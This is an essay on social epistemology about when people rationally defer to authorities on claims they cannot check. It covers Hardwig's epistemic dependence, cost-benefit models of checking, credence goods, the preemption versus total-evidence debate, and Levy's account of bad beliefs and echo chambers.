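# Deference to human and AI authorities on claims that people cannot check

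## Why people take most of their beliefs from others

Most people who believe that a vaccine is safe have never looked at the evidence. They took the word of a doctor, a health agency, a newspaper or, lately, an AI system. Philosophers call this deference, which means adopting a belief because a source holds or states it, without weighing the reasons for it oneself. The Gifford lecture *Belief and Evidence (II)* gives the examples of the size of China and the restoration of Charles II in 1660, which everyone in the hall would have claimed to know, though they had only other people's word for it. Deference is one of the main subjects of social epistemology, the branch of the theory of knowledge that deals with how people rely on one another, and economists have studied it as a problem of costs. Writers in both fields disagree about whether deference is rational and how often it leaves whole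 communities in error.

Someone who set out to check a vaccine alone would need the trial records and enough statistics to judge whether the vaccinated and unvaccinated groups were comparable at the start. Trials miss rare harms, so she would also have to follow people after the vaccine went on sale. For an injury that affects one person in 100,000, she would need about 300,000 vaccinated people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. One case would tell her little unless she knew how often the same injury occurs in unvaccinated people. She would also need some immunology, and access to the factory to check that the vials' contents match the label. Even then, she would be relying on software, instruments and textbooks that other people made.

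A claim is uncheckable for people who lack the time, money, skill or access to find out whether it is true without relying on its source, though others may be able to check it. Societies deal with this through a division of epistemic labour, in which different people find out different things and rely on one another for the rest. Philosophers of science also use a related phrase, "the division of cognitive labor", which is the title of Kitcher (1990). *The Division of Epistemic Labour* (Brennan 2010) traces the idea to Adam Smith, who thought that people become good at a branch of inquiry mainly by sticking to it, whatever their natural gifts. On this view, specialisation is limited only by the number of people available to specialise. As specialisation grows, the members of a society collectively know more, but each can check a smaller share of that knowledge.

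### Authorities and experts

An epistemic authority is a source that is much better placed than oneself to know about a subject, or that one believes to be. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, calls someone a de facto authority if she has a substantial lead over the other person, and a recognised authority if the other person also correctly believes that she has it. Some philosophers require only the belief, so on their accounts a convincing quack is an authority for his followers. The lead must be large, so someone who is right 80% of the time is not normally an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time. It is also limited to a given subject and period, since a virologist has no special expertise in plumbing and a doctor's knowledge can become outdated.

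Expertise differs from authority, although people often use the words interchangeably. Authority is a relation between two parties, whereas expertise depends on how much someone knows compared with people in general. Jäger quotes the philosopher Alvin Goldman's definition, on which an expert has more true beliefs and fewer false ones about a domain than most people do, and also has a very substantial number of true ones in absolute terms. The last condition is needed because someone can know more than most people about a subject without being an expert. Eder and Brössel point out in *Experts* that an educated adult knows more than most people about many subjects in any population with plenty of children. They also report that no definition of "expert" is widely accepted.

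A grandmother who explains to a small child how fish breathe is an authority for that child, even though she is not an expert on fish (Jäger takes the case from the philosopher Michel Croce). Conversely, an expert may be unable or unwilling to help a layperson who asks her a question. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* points out that people can also rely on experts without believing them on their authority. For example, a juror who follows a statistician's calculation line by line, and accepts it because each line is correct, relies on the expert's work without deferring to her.

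### Hardwig's argument

The modern discussion starts from Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). Hardwig lists things he believes without having the evidence for them: that smoking causes lung cancer, that his car stalls because of the carburettor, and that his irregular heartbeat is of a particular harmless-sounding kind. He can imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them.

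Hardwig first argues that a layperson can have good reasons to believe a claim even when only an expert has the evidence, provided the layperson has good reasons to believe that the expert has good reasons. The layperson might know, for example, that the expert has carried out the necessary inquiry. This holds even if the layperson could never carry out the inquiry, judge its quality or understand its result. Hardwig argues that anyone who denies this must accept the odd conclusion that the more a culture finds out, the less rational its members' beliefs become. This would follow because, in a complex culture, more is known that bears on each belief than any one person could learn.

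Hardwig's second and bolder claim is that a layperson who read up on every question and then judged the experts' answers would end up with beliefs that were "relatively uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested", and so less rational than the ones he could have had by deferring. Kant's maxim "think for oneself", which he considered basic to avoiding error, could be taken to require this of a responsible layperson. A patient who studies his symptoms and makes his own diagnosis replaces a better judgement with a worse one. He may raise objections, and the doctor may concede one, but only someone with the doctor's training can tell whether it matters. Asking other doctors about the first one is sensible, but the patient then depends on their judgement too.

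Experts also rely on others for much of what they believe. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors, which reported 47 sightings of a short-lived type of particle. The series of experiments behind it cost perhaps $10 million. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, collecting the data took perhaps another 50, and one of the five groups that analysed the data spent about 60 more on roughly a third of it. Many of the authors would not know how a given number in the paper was obtained. One of them, William Bugg, expected another team to have a considerably better technique within three years, so a physicist who tried to repeat the work alone would have finished long after anyone needed the result.

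Hardwig allows exceptions. A layperson may refuse to defer if the expert has an interest in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. If the experts are divided and ranking them does not settle the matter, the layperson should suspend belief if possible. Rational deference is impossible for someone who cannot find out who the experts are, but Hardwig considers this uncommon because most people can find someone better informed who can refer them to someone who knows more. The argument is weak here, since he admits that a layperson's questions will expose only the more obvious quacks. Critics of deference press hardest on whether there are better tests for telling experts from impostors.

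Hardwig holds that a layperson's reasons for trusting an expert are evidence only that the expert knows what she is talking about, not evidence for her claim, because the case for the claim is no stronger after the layperson hears about the expert than it was before. Almassi's *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* (2007) keeps Hardwig's account of dependence but rejects this thesis, arguing that it leads to needless paradox. Almassi seems right. Learning about the expert adds nothing to what the experts already had, but it gives the layperson information that makes the claim more probable, and that is what evidence ordinarily means. If an expert's word is evidence, the layperson could in principle weigh it with his own reasons. Philosophers who hold the preemption view say that it should replace those reasons.

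### What a check is worth

Hardwig argues mostly from competence. The political theorist Russell Hardin reached a similar conclusion by considering the time and money that learning takes. His *How Do You Know?* (2009) tries to explain people's beliefs by supposing that they are trying to act reasonably under severe limits on what they can learn. In a passage quoted in *Book and Software Reviews*, he bases the theory on three facts: knowledge is valuable, so people seek it; acquiring it often takes time and money that they could use for other things; and much of it is "happenstance knowledge", which people picked up by luck and have available when they need it. His earlier article, *If it rained knowledge* (2003), applies this to science. Ordinary people have little use for modern physics and do not learn it, but they sometimes need medical knowledge and look for it, mostly by deciding whom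 to count as an expert.

A small calculation shows how the choice works. Say that an authority is right 90% of the time, that a full check would raise this to 98%, that being right is worth 100 and being wrong nothing, and that the check costs 20. Deferring is worth 90 on average. Checking is worth 98 less 20, which is 78. The check gains 8 and costs 20, so a sensible person defers. In general, if *p* is the authority's accuracy, *q* the accuracy after a check, *V* the value of being right and *c* the cost, checking pays only when

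(*q* − *p*) × *V* > *c*.

If the other figures stay the same, one person has reason to check only when being right is worth more than 250 or the authority's accuracy is below 78%. This is why someone may reasonably take a pharmacist's word about a cough syrup but look for a second opinion before an operation.

Hardwig's point bears on *q*, because the calculation assumes that the person who checks ends up more accurate than the authority, and an amateur often will not. If she would be right only 70% of the time after studying the question herself, replacing the authority's verdict with her own loses 20 even when the study takes no time or money. Hardwig quotes Michael Polanyi and Harry Prosch, who say that a layman let loose in an observatory or a laboratory could rightly assume he had made a mistake if his observation contradicted established science. Extra money or free time can remove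 the obstacle for people who lack only those, but people who lack competence need training, and for some people and some subjects even training will not be enough.

A check that isn't worthwhile for one person can be worthwhile when several people share it. If one person's check could serve 1,000 people, it would gain 8 for each of them, or 8,000 in all, still at a cost of 20. Three people would be enough to make it worthwhile, since 3 × 8 is 24. But the person who checks bears the full cost and gains only 8, so if everyone weighs only their own gain, nobody checks and all 1,000 stay at 90%. Economists call such a check a public good because many people can use it without using it up. Individuals acting separately supply too little of such goods. Brennan describes the same pattern in markets. A customer who sees that a trader is still in business takes this as a sign that other customers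 have found him honest, so she doesn't ask about him herself. Brennan notes that this free riding "creates a niche for untrustworthy players", which leads to more fraud than is optimal.

When the checker shares her result, the other 999 people still defer, because they have to take her word for what she found. In the example, they switch from an authority that is right 90% of the time to one that is right 98% of the time. Some people have to judge the evidence for themselves, or the rest would have no one worth following. Dellsén makes the related argument in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy* that the old ideal of intellectual independence still suits those who serve as experts.

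Hardin's critics think he is too lenient. Adler (2010), reviewing Hardin's *How Do You Know?* under the same title, objects that the internet has made many facts easy to find. He compared the American health care plans of the day in about the time it takes to read a few newspaper articles. The example weakens Hardin's case less than it seems to, because Adler first found somebody else's comparison. Searching helped him reach an authority much more than it helped him do without one, although the links to the original plans did make real checking easier. Adler's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that people who have good reason to stay ignorant of a subject still voice strong opinions about it, and so imply that they have adequate evidence. For example, someone who defers to a source that is right 90% of the time is entitled to be 90% confident and no more.

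### Claims whose truth the user never sees

The calculation also requires people to know how accurate their source is. How they could know depends on the kind of claim. Anyone can check some claims at once, such as the opening hours of a shop. Most people cannot check a forecast of rain tomorrow when it is made, but they will know by tomorrow evening whether it was right, and after a few months they will have a fair idea of how good the forecaster is. For other claims, people never find out whether the source was right. A man who takes a pill to prevent a heart attack, and has no heart attack, cannot tell whether he would have had one without the pill.

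Economists draw nearly the same distinctions among products. In *The Economics of Credence Goods*, Dulleck and Kerschbamer explain that buyers can judge search goods, such as clothes, by inspecting them before buying, and experience goods, such as wine, by consuming them. In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, Darby and Karni (1973) added credence goods, whose quality remains costly to judge even after the purchase. Repairs are the standard example, because the owner of a repaired car still does not know whether it needed a new engine or a turn of a screw.

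Brennan is more hopeful about knowledge that is built into products. He has no idea how an internal combustion engine works, but he can tell which of two cars drives better. He is right, but this kind of check covers less than it seems to. If a car drives well after a repair, that is evidence that the mechanic can fix cars, but no evidence that the car needed the work.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, work out how a dishonest expert would exploit customers who cannot check the expert's advice or work. If a customer pays only when the car runs and cannot see the work, the garage does a minor repair and charges for a major one. If he asks to see the replaced part, the garage can no longer charge for work it did not do, but it may replace a sound part because he still cannot check whether the repair was needed. They also cite some evidence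 of such overtreatment from a Swiss study, which found that the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. This is consistent with surgeons operating less readily on patients who can judge their advice, though doctors' families may also be healthier or warier of surgery.

Fraud is only part of the problem, because the same lack of feedback can mislead an honest authority. A doctor who prescribes an antibiotic for a cold sees the patient recover within the week, as the patient would have done without it, and both think better of the drug. Their own experience won't reveal the mistake. Correction, the replacement of a false belief by a true one after new evidence or testimony, has to come from someone who has compared treated patients with untreated ones. The doctor and patient will have to take that person's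 word too, and they may not want to. In a passage quoted on Econlib, Hardin extends his theory to beliefs that people already hold, arguing that they keep a belief despite rival knowledge when the drawbacks of revising it seem to outweigh the benefits. A belief is entrenched if it persists after good evidence against it arrives.

Deference therefore raises two questions. The first is when believing authorities leads people to mostly true beliefs. The second is when people can find out that their authorities were wrong and change their minds.

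## The case for deferring instead of judging for oneself

How often deference leads people to the truth depends partly on what they do with their existing opinions. Take a patient who thinks a mole on her arm is harmless because it has not changed in years and her sister has one like it. A dermatologist examines the mole and tells her it is probably cancerous. On the preemption view, the dermatologist's judgement replaces the patient's own reasons, which should no longer affect what she believes about the mole. On the total evidence view, the dermatologist's judgement is a strong reason that she should weigh together with her own.

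Linda Zagzebski, the best-known defender of preemption, adapted the idea from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. She holds that people may treat someone as an authority if they conscientiously judge that they are more likely to reach the truth by believing what the authority believes than by working the question out themselves. Their reason for believing the authority does not depend on what the authority believes. If the dermatologist had called the mole harmless, the patient would have had the same reason to believe that. Arnon Keren also defends preemption, as do Constantin and Grundmann in joint work. Trent Dougherty, Katherine Dormandy, Jennifer Lackey and Jäger hold versions of the total evidence view.

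### The track record argument

Raz argues for preemption by comparing error rates. Suppose a layperson makes up her own mind on each question, then gives the authority's verdict some extra weight when they disagree. When the extra weight leads her to adopt the authority's answer, she is wrong only as often as the authority is. In the remaining cases she keeps her own answer and does worse than the authority. She can match the authority's record only by letting the authority's verdict settle every case.

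Suppose a dermatologist and a patient each answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions about moles. The dermatologist is right 90% of the time and the patient 70%. Their errors are independent, so the patient is still right 70% of the time, on average, on the questions the dermatologist gets wrong.

| | Patient right | Patient wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist right | 63 | 27 |
| Dermatologist wrong | 7 | 3 |

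The patient gets 90 answers right if she always defers and 70 if she always trusts herself. If she sides with herself in half of the 34 disagreements, without knowing which ones she got right, she gets 80. Raz is therefore right that relying on herself occasionally makes her less accurate.

But the same table supports the total evidence view. When the patient and the dermatologist agree, the dermatologist is right in 63 cases out of 66, or 95%. When they disagree, the dermatologist is right in 27 out of 34, or 79%. Because 79% is well above half, a patient who weighs both opinions correctly will still follow the dermatologist every time. She reaches the same verdicts as a patient who preempts, but her confidence is more accurate, since she is 95% sure when they agree and 79% sure when they disagree, instead of 90% sure in every case. The track record argument counts only against people who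 give their own opinions too much weight.

Varying confidence with agreement makes it only slightly more accurate on average. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, squares the gap between confidence and the truth (1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one), so lower scores are better. Constant 90% confidence scores 0.090, and confidence that varies with agreement scores 0.084. The difference matters most when a decision depends on it. The check in the earlier example cost 20 and raised accuracy from 90% to 98%, for a net loss of 12. If the check works as well when the patient and the dermatologist disagree, the net loss in those cases is less than 2. Disagreement can therefore be a reason to consider a second opinion even when the authority's answer is still the best guess.

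All this assumes that errors are independent. If the patient took her opinion from a leaflet that the dermatologist wrote, their agreement is not new evidence. She also should not adjust the dermatologist's verdict for a fact that the dermatologist has already considered. If the dermatologist is 86% sure of a diagnosis after considering the mole's colour, a patient who starts from 86% and becomes more confident because of the colour is counting it twice. Checking the same evidence again can still be useful. If a client adds up his receipts and gets the same total as his accountant, both have some reason to be more confident that she added correctly.

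Keren defends preemption but does not think the track record argument establishes it, because a layperson can also suspend judgement. A patient who gave no answer whenever she and the dermatologist disagreed would make 3 mistakes instead of 10, but she would also get 63 answers right instead of 90. On the 34 disputed questions, the dermatologist is right on 27 and wrong on 7, so suspending judgement is better than deferring only if a wrong answer is nearly four times as bad as a right answer is good.

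Lackey suggests that laypeople could also beat the authority's record by deferring except when they are certain that the authority is wrong. This works if their certainty is a reliable sign of the authority's mistakes. But people who can reliably spot those mistakes are better placed than the authority on those questions. The patient in the table cannot tell the 7 disagreements where she is right from the 27 where she is wrong.

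### Knowing something the authority does not

The patient does know that the mole has not changed in years, which the dermatologist won't know unless the patient mentions it. The philosopher Ned Hall distinguishes experts who have more information from experts who are better at judging what the information means. The dermatologist is better at judging moles, but she may know less about the history of this one.

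Adam Elga proposes that a layperson who has evidence the authority lacks should believe what the authority would believe if she also had that evidence. In symbols, if A(*p*) is the authority's confidence in a claim *p*, and *e* is the extra evidence, the layperson should adopt A(*p* | *e*), the authority's confidence in *p* given *e*. This proposal departs from strict preemption because it counts the patient's fact, and from the total evidence view because it doesn't count the patient's own opinion about how important that fact is.

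A new fact has to be strong evidence to overturn a confident authority's verdict. If the dermatologist is 90% sure, the odds are nine to one that she is right, so the fact changes the verdict only if it is more than nine times as probable when she is wrong as when she is right. A fact that is three times as probable when she is wrong lowers the probability that she is right to 75%, which doesn't change the verdict.

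Laypeople are also poor at guessing how an authority would interpret a new fact. Suppose a chief inspector names a murder suspect without disclosing her evidence, and an amateur detective then finds a clue that seems to implicate someone else. The clue might fit the inspector's case in a way that he cannot see. He does best to give her the clue and defer to her revised judgement, and the patient likewise does best to tell the dermatologist about the mole.

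### Being less than certain of the authority

Critics of preemption often use the case of a trusted doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills every hour. If the doctor's judgement replaces all the patient's reasons, it seems the patient must take the pills. Zagzebski replies that the patient's belief that he should not take so many pills is more likely to be true than his belief that the doctor is a good guide to his health.

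The reply works if preemption forbids only regarding someone as an authority on a question while refusing to defer to her on it. The patient can then comply by ceasing to regard the doctor as an authority. He should do so if he was 99% sure that the doctor knew better but is 99.9999% sure that nobody should take 4,000 pills an hour. But he is then using his own knowledge of pills to decide whether to defer, so his reasons still affect the outcome and become irrelevant only once he has settled whom to trust.

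A milder form of the problem arises whenever someone is less than certain that an authority knows better. One formal model of deference handles it by averaging. Let *A* be the authority's confidence in a claim, *S* the layperson's own, and *w* the probability, by the layperson's lights, that the authority is better placed. The layperson's new confidence should be

*w* × *A* + (1 − *w*) × *S*.

Suppose the dermatologist is 90% sure that the mole is cancerous. The patient was 20% sure before hearing this, and she is 95% sure that the dermatologist is better placed to judge. Her new confidence should be 86.5%. It would be 90% if she were certain that the dermatologist was better placed, which is full preemption, and 55% if she thought the two of them equally likely to be better placed. Since hardly anyone should be certain of an authority, the total evidence view is correct in principle. In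 practice, a patient with good reason to trust her doctor will end up within a few points of the doctor's confidence.

The formula suits only laypeople who have nothing to add to what the authority knows. When two parties' errors are independent, their agreement should make people surer than either party would be alone. In the table, agreement between someone who is right 90% of the time and someone who is right 70% of the time justified 95% confidence. Averaging cannot produce that result, because an average always lies between the two numbers that go into it.

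Comparisons of accuracy also leave out understanding, which Jäger considers one of the main aims of a rational person. He wants authorities to help people understand the reasons for a belief. A patient who asks what makes a mole suspicious may not judge her current mole any more accurately, but she will know what to look for if she finds another.

### Rational belief in falsehoods

People who reject vaccines also defer to sources that they trust. Levy (2022), in *Bad Beliefs*, calls a belief bad if it conflicts with what the relevant authorities believe, even though the evidence for their view, or the fact that they hold it, is publicly available. His examples include the denial of climate change and evolution. Levy argues that in central cases the believers are responding to their evidence as they should, whereas psychologists and philosophers often blame such beliefs on bias or on the mental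 shortcuts that people take when time is short.

He compares them to a visitor who gets lost because pranksters have altered the tourist office's map. The visitor reads the map correctly and has no reason to suspect it, so the fault is in the map. In the case of climate change, the altered map is a false picture of who is reliable. Few people can judge temperature records, so nearly everyone relies on higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how strong the case for a claim is and how other people have judged it. Someone whose trusted sources all call global warming a hoax has higher-order evidence that it is one. A person who accepts climate change because she trusts scientists has usually reasoned in much the same way, but from better sources.

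If this argument is sound, teaching people to reason better will do little. Levy recommends improving the epistemic environment, meaning the people, institutions and messages that a society learns from. People give more weight to a speaker who seems to be an expert, to several speakers who agree, and to speakers who share their values. One remedy is therefore to make it harder for non-experts to look like experts. Levy accepts that better education would help somewhat, but he doesn't think it should be the main effort.

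The argument shows that a belief can be false, and even absurd to outsiders, without being irrational. Showing that most actual deniers are rational also requires showing that they had good reason to rank their sources as they did. A believer who has heard from only one kind of source is in a different position from one who knows that nearly all scientists disagree with her preacher but still trusts the preacher more.

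### Doing one's own research

Levy (2022), in *Do your own research!*, points out that people who reject official accounts often look into the evidence themselves more than people who accept them. During the Covid-19 pandemic, some online groups that opposed masks held tutorials on collecting and analysing data, and encouraged members to study infection rates county by county. Levy thinks this research helps explain their errors because, as Hardwig also held, amateurs judge technical evidence badly.

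In *Bad Beliefs*, Neil Levy says that he often meets sophisticated arguments that he knows are wrong, though he cannot say how. One example was a book denying that carbon dioxide warms the planet, which he saw advertised on a publisher's website. Its author, he says, had a doctorate in atmospheric science and had published in reputable journals. The philosopher Quassim Cassam thinks that people who cannot refute such an argument must still engage with it or lose their right to be confident. Saul Kripke thought that they may sometimes ignore it, as he ignored an article defending astrology that he could not refute. The disagreement is partly about how easily laypeople can find the flaw in a bad argument. Levy's experience supports Kripke on this point, at least for arguments by people with real training.

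Laypeople still have to find out whom to believe, and for this Levy recommends "shallow research", or consulting reliable sources written for non-experts. Someone troubled by David Irving's Holocaust denial can read the historian Richard Evans and the Wikipedia article on Irving without going to the German archives. She will mostly be finding out which historian to trust. Deeper research is also worthwhile if she wants to understand the experts' view and doesn't expect to overturn it. A pupil whose experiment fails to confirm Hooke's law, on the stretching of springs, can learn a lot about springs even though the mistake is almost certainly hers. She should doubt the experts' view only after many varied failures, and even then she should consult other people before rejecting it.

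He allows that laypeople sometimes correct experts, especially when the experts have excluded people who know something relevant, such as indigenous people who know how to manage their land. But he also claims that judging for oneself rarely does better than deferring to even an unreliable authority, which seems too strong. A layperson who is right 70% of the time should not defer to an authority who is right 60% of the time, though it is hard to know when one is in that situation. He admits that people cannot test an authority's reliability independently of institutions, and advises them to defer to the institutions that the rest of civil society accepts as authoritative. This advice fails when all those institutions are wrong together, as he says happened in the Soviet Union, where scientific institutions backed Trofim Lysenko's false biology for political reasons, with disastrous results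 for farming.

### Avoiding arguments against the consensus

If laypeople judge technical arguments badly, they might do better not to read the wrong ones. Millar argues in *Epistemic Obligations of the Laity* that when scientists clearly agree on an issue, laypeople are obliged to avoid unnecessary exposure to material that opposes the consensus. Experts have no such obligation, because they know enough to reject most of the false claims and may learn something from the rest. Levy proposed a different rule in 2006, that people should avoid whatever contradicts their present beliefs. Under Millar's rule, someone who denies climate change should stop reading other deniers but has no such reason to avoid climate scientists' reports.

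The case for deferring comes from psychology. Gilbert and colleagues gave people statements about a crime and warned them that some came from unrelated reports. Readers distracted by another task judged the criminal more harshly when the irrelevant statements made the crime sound worse. Pantazi and colleagues later found a similar tendency in readers who weren't distracted. Repetition strengthens this tendency. In a study by Henkel and Mattson, people who had read a statement three times over two weeks judged it probably or certainly true almost 70% of the time, despite a warning that its source was unreliable.

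False claims can also do harm without convincing anyone, by cancelling the effect of true ones. Van der Linden and colleagues found that people estimated scientific agreement more accurately after being told that 97% of climate scientists accept human-caused climate change. The gain disappeared when people also read a false claim that there was no consensus. Millar adds that looking up a correction afterwards is a poor remedy, because corrections usually undo only part of the damage and their benefit tends to fade.

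These findings cast some doubt on Levy's advice about reading for understanding. He expects people to study arguments against the experts without giving those arguments much weight, but many of Henkel and Mattson's readers came to believe what they read despite being warned. Those readers knew little about the statements beforehand, however. Millar accepts that people tend to reject claims that conflict with what they already believe, so someone who knows the consensus and some of the reasons for it is better protected than those readers were.

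The rule would do the most harm when the consensus is wrong. Experts would keep reading their critics, so the consensus could still change, but laypeople would learn of the mistake only when the experts admitted it. The rule also requires people to know what the consensus is. Millar thinks this is often easy, since they can look up surveys of scientists or statements by scientific academies. It is harder for someone who regards her church or party as the better authority on the question. Millar thinks such a person is unreasonable, because shared values may make a leader less likely to deceive her but don't make him better at answering scientific questions. This is a serious objection to Levy's view that her belief is rational.

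### The doomsday leader

Simpson and Handfield (2025) make a similar objection in *Against Radical Epistemic Environmentalism*. They agree with Levy that improving people's sources usually does more good than training people to think critically. But they argue that his account makes it too easy to count as rational, and that it gives no way to distinguish sensible deference from groupthink. For example, someone who believes on her preacher's word that the earth is a few thousand years old knows that many people disagree. Even if it is rational to defer, that does not explain why she should give the preacher so much more weight than the geologists.

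Levy gives the example of nineteenth-century European explorers who dismissed indigenous people's advice about diet, though it could have saved their lives. He concludes that they should have deferred more. Simpson and Handfield reply that the explorers did defer to other people, about navigation and much else, and that their mistake was to defer only to members of their own group, as the preacher's follower does.

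The problem is hardest when two authorities disagree. Levy thinks that laypeople can easily recognise the markers of expertise, such as a professorship, but are bad at judging expertise from the quality of someone's arguments. Simpson and Handfield imagine a student whose biology professor says the evidence has settled that evolution is true, while her philosophy professor says biologists accept evolution partly through something like indoctrination. Both are professors, so she cannot use the markers of expertise to decide whom to believe.

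Simpson and Handfield's main example is a man who, along with teachers and lawyers, follows a clever and charismatic leader. The leader has predicted that the world will end on a certain date. The date passes, and the leader explains why the end will come a year later. The follower has begun to worry, and he asks an apparently credible outsider, who tells him he has joined a cult. The follower may be unable to check the leader's astronomy, and the leader still has all his earlier markers of credibility, but the follower can see that the story does not make sense. Simpson and Handfield say he should stop deferring. They think Levy cannot agree, because Levy recommended "relatively unquestioning deference" to authoritative sources and wrote that dogmatism was a better strategy than trying to judge between experts.

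They also argue that Levy's remedy needs people who do not defer in this way, because somebody has to examine sources' track records, methods and incentives to decide which ones deserve trust. A society would stop learning if everyone followed the accepted authorities, but it would waste effort if everyone investigated everything. They conclude that a community needs a mixture, and that the best mixture depends on how many members are already investigating.

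In *Being Rational about Radical Environmentalism*, Levy (2025) replies to critics who accuse him of treating whatever helps a group to acquire knowledge as rational for its members. He says they have misread him, though he accepts some of the blame. In his view, deferring is rational because other people's testimony is evidence, and it remains rational when that evidence happens to mislead. The preface to his book *Bad Beliefs* supports him on this. The misunderstanding came partly from the book's long discussion of copying. In one experiment, an adult pulled sweets closer with a rake held the wrong way up, so many slipped through. Chimpanzees turned the rake over, while children tended to copy the adult. Levy used such findings to explain how people pass on techniques they don't understand, but he now says his argument doesn't need them.

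He also denies recommending uncritical deference. He thinks people already filter what they hear by considering the speaker's competence and motives and the plausibility of the claim. For example, the order of names on a ballot significantly affects only voters who have nothing else to go on. He accepts the case for a mixture of strategies too, in which most people defer on most subjects and dissent only where they have real expertise.

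Levy, discussing the doomsday leader, rejects any general rule that people should heavily discount testimony when they think they have detected an excuse. Climate sceptics, for example, think scientists started saying "climate change" instead of "global warming" because cold winters had embarrassed the forecasters. Levy holds that laypeople who believe they have caught experts out are usually mistaken, and that they should never conclude this without help from others who have expertise.

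Levy is probably right about experts in general, but the follower doubts whether the leader is an expert at all. The follower can also see for himself that the world did not end, whereas climate sceptics have to interpret a change of wording. Suppose he starts out 95% sure that the leader is genuine, and would notice an apparent excuse in 20% of a genuine authority's explanations and in 80% of an impostor's. After one apparent excuse, he should still be 83% sure. If the leader keeps postponing the end, and each new excuse is separate evidence, he should be 54% sure after the second and 23% sure after the third. So Levy can explain why a rational follower might stay after one failed prophecy, but Simpson and Handfield are right that he should eventually leave if the prophecies keep failing.

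Levy is less convincing on stranger beliefs. In a 2020 Ipsos poll, half of Americans said they either believed or were unsure about the QAnon conspiracy theory, which alleges satanic child abuse at the highest levels of government. Levy thinks rational people could not accept claims with so little support, and suggests that many respondents were joking, provoking the pollsters or showing support for their party. Some surely were, but he needs independent evidence in each case. Otherwise, he could protect his theory by calling every irrational belief insincere.

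His advice to consult experts would serve the doomsday follower well. The follower has already asked an outsider, who gave him the right answer. Whether that answer helps him depends on whether he still thinks outsiders are worth listening to.

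## The case that deference can trap a community in error

The doomsday follower could at least see that the world had not ended. Many people who trust a bad authority never get such clear evidence of error, and some philosophers think that deference makes them less able to notice subtler evidence. Zagzebski also allows people to treat a source as an authority if they conscientiously judge that the beliefs they take from it will survive their own reflection better than beliefs they work out alone. In *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, Lackey (2018) imagines someone who grew up among white supremacists. Such a person will probably judge that the supremacists pass this test, because she reflects with beliefs she got from them. Lackey objects that the test therefore makes the beliefs of supremacists, cults and terrorists rational, and that the more insular a community is, the more easily its beliefs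 pass.

In another of Lackey's cases, a pastor tells a churchgoer that women are morally inferior to men. The churchgoer has known many women and men, and has a great deal of evidence that the pastor is wrong. If the pastor's word replaces her own reasons, she can't use that evidence or any she comes across later.

The loss grows with time. Suppose she is 95% sure that the pastor is a good guide to morality, and then sees ten separate things that are each one and a half times as likely if he is a bad guide. After the first, she should still be 93% sure of him. After all ten, she should be 25% sure, but she will get there only if she has kept count. Someone who dismisses each piece of evidence as it arrives stays at 95%. Grundmann defends preemption in *Preemptive Authority*, but describes the same difference. A reason that an authority's word merely outweighs still counts, and may change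 the conclusion later when combined with others, whereas a preempted reason counts for nothing. He therefore rejects Zagzebski's reply to the case of the 4,000 pills, since the patient would be judging the doctor by beliefs about pills that he is supposed to have set aside.

Grundmann's safeguard limits what an authority can preempt. On his account, the pastor's word replaces only the churchgoer's reasons about the subject itself, and only those that she has no reason to think he overlooked. She may still use other kinds of reasons, such as the opinions of other experts or a contradiction in what he says. Grundmann thinks this is enough, because people are often wrong about what is absurd. If a rope fitted tightly around the equator were made 12 metres longer, it would stand about 1.9 metres off the ground all the way round. Most people guess that the gap would be close to zero, and they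 would be foolish to dismiss a mathematician who told them otherwise.

The safeguard helps a churchgoer who knows of and respects other moral authorities, but it does little for the supremacists' child, whose community taught her which other authorities deserve respect. Lackey, who holds a version of the total evidence view, would treat experts as advisers and judge them partly by how well they explain, listen and answer questions. Treating experts this way would let the churchgoer use what she knows about women. But a child who carefully weighs the evidence her community gave her will mostly arrive back at its beliefs. A charming fraud could also do well by Lackey's criteria, since he can explain clearly and listen well.

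Lackey argues more persuasively that people who reject an authority after years of deference have little left to judge with. They have had no need to look for other evidence, hear opposing views or think through what the authority told them. Lackey (2021), in *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*, adds that some experts exploit people who set their own reasons aside, as when a doctor touches a patient improperly and passes it off as treatment.

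The total evidence view reduces the risk of being trapped, because it lets contrary evidence add up, but it doesn't eliminate that risk. On either view, a person who trusts the wrong authority needs some way to discover the mistake without relying on that authority.

### How outsiders recognise an expert

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Goldman asks how a novice could choose between experts who disagree. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, illustrates the problem with two climatologists who recommend very different measures, each citing atmospheric studies and complex statistics. The novice cannot judge the studies or the climatologists' criticisms of each other. She can watch them argue. An expert who answers every point is somewhat more likely to know the subject, but some people argue well about things they don't understand. She can also ask how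 many other experts take each side, though philosophers dispute how much that shows. Goldman considers the experts' track records the most promising evidence.

Goldman argues that a novice can sometimes tell whether an expert's past answers were right without asking another expert, because some claims that a novice cannot check at first can be checked later. The owner of a broken machine may not understand a repairman's diagnosis, but she can see whether the machine runs after he has acted on it. Nguyen adds predictions, which anyone can understand at once and check by waiting, and feats of skill, such as hitting a target with an axe to prove expertise in axe-throwing.

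A short record can be informative. If a good mechanic gets 90% of cars running again and a bad one gets 45%, each success doubles the odds that a mechanic is good. A customer who starts at 50% should be 67% sure after one success and 97% sure after five. But the record covers only what the customer can see, so it won't show that a mechanic replaces parts that still work.

Nguyen calls a domain obvious if an average adult can tell success in it from failure. A whole field can be obvious even when outsiders cannot judge any one member. Hardly anyone can assess an aeronautical engineer's calculations, but everyone knows that planes rarely crash. That gives outsiders a reason to trust the field's standards, and so to trust its licences and peer review, and an engineer who has passed both. Obviousness comes in degrees. Checking an accountant's work, for example, takes some algebra, which many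 but not all adults know.

A domain is subtle if outsiders have no such test. Nguyen admits he could not tell a good proof in number theory from mechanically generated garbage. Someone looking for advice in a subtle domain may fall for an individual fraud. She may also have to wonder whether the entire field is fraudulent, as some people say of wine tasting because ordinary drinkers can't tell expensive wine from cheap. Even if she finds the real experts, they may disagree with each other.

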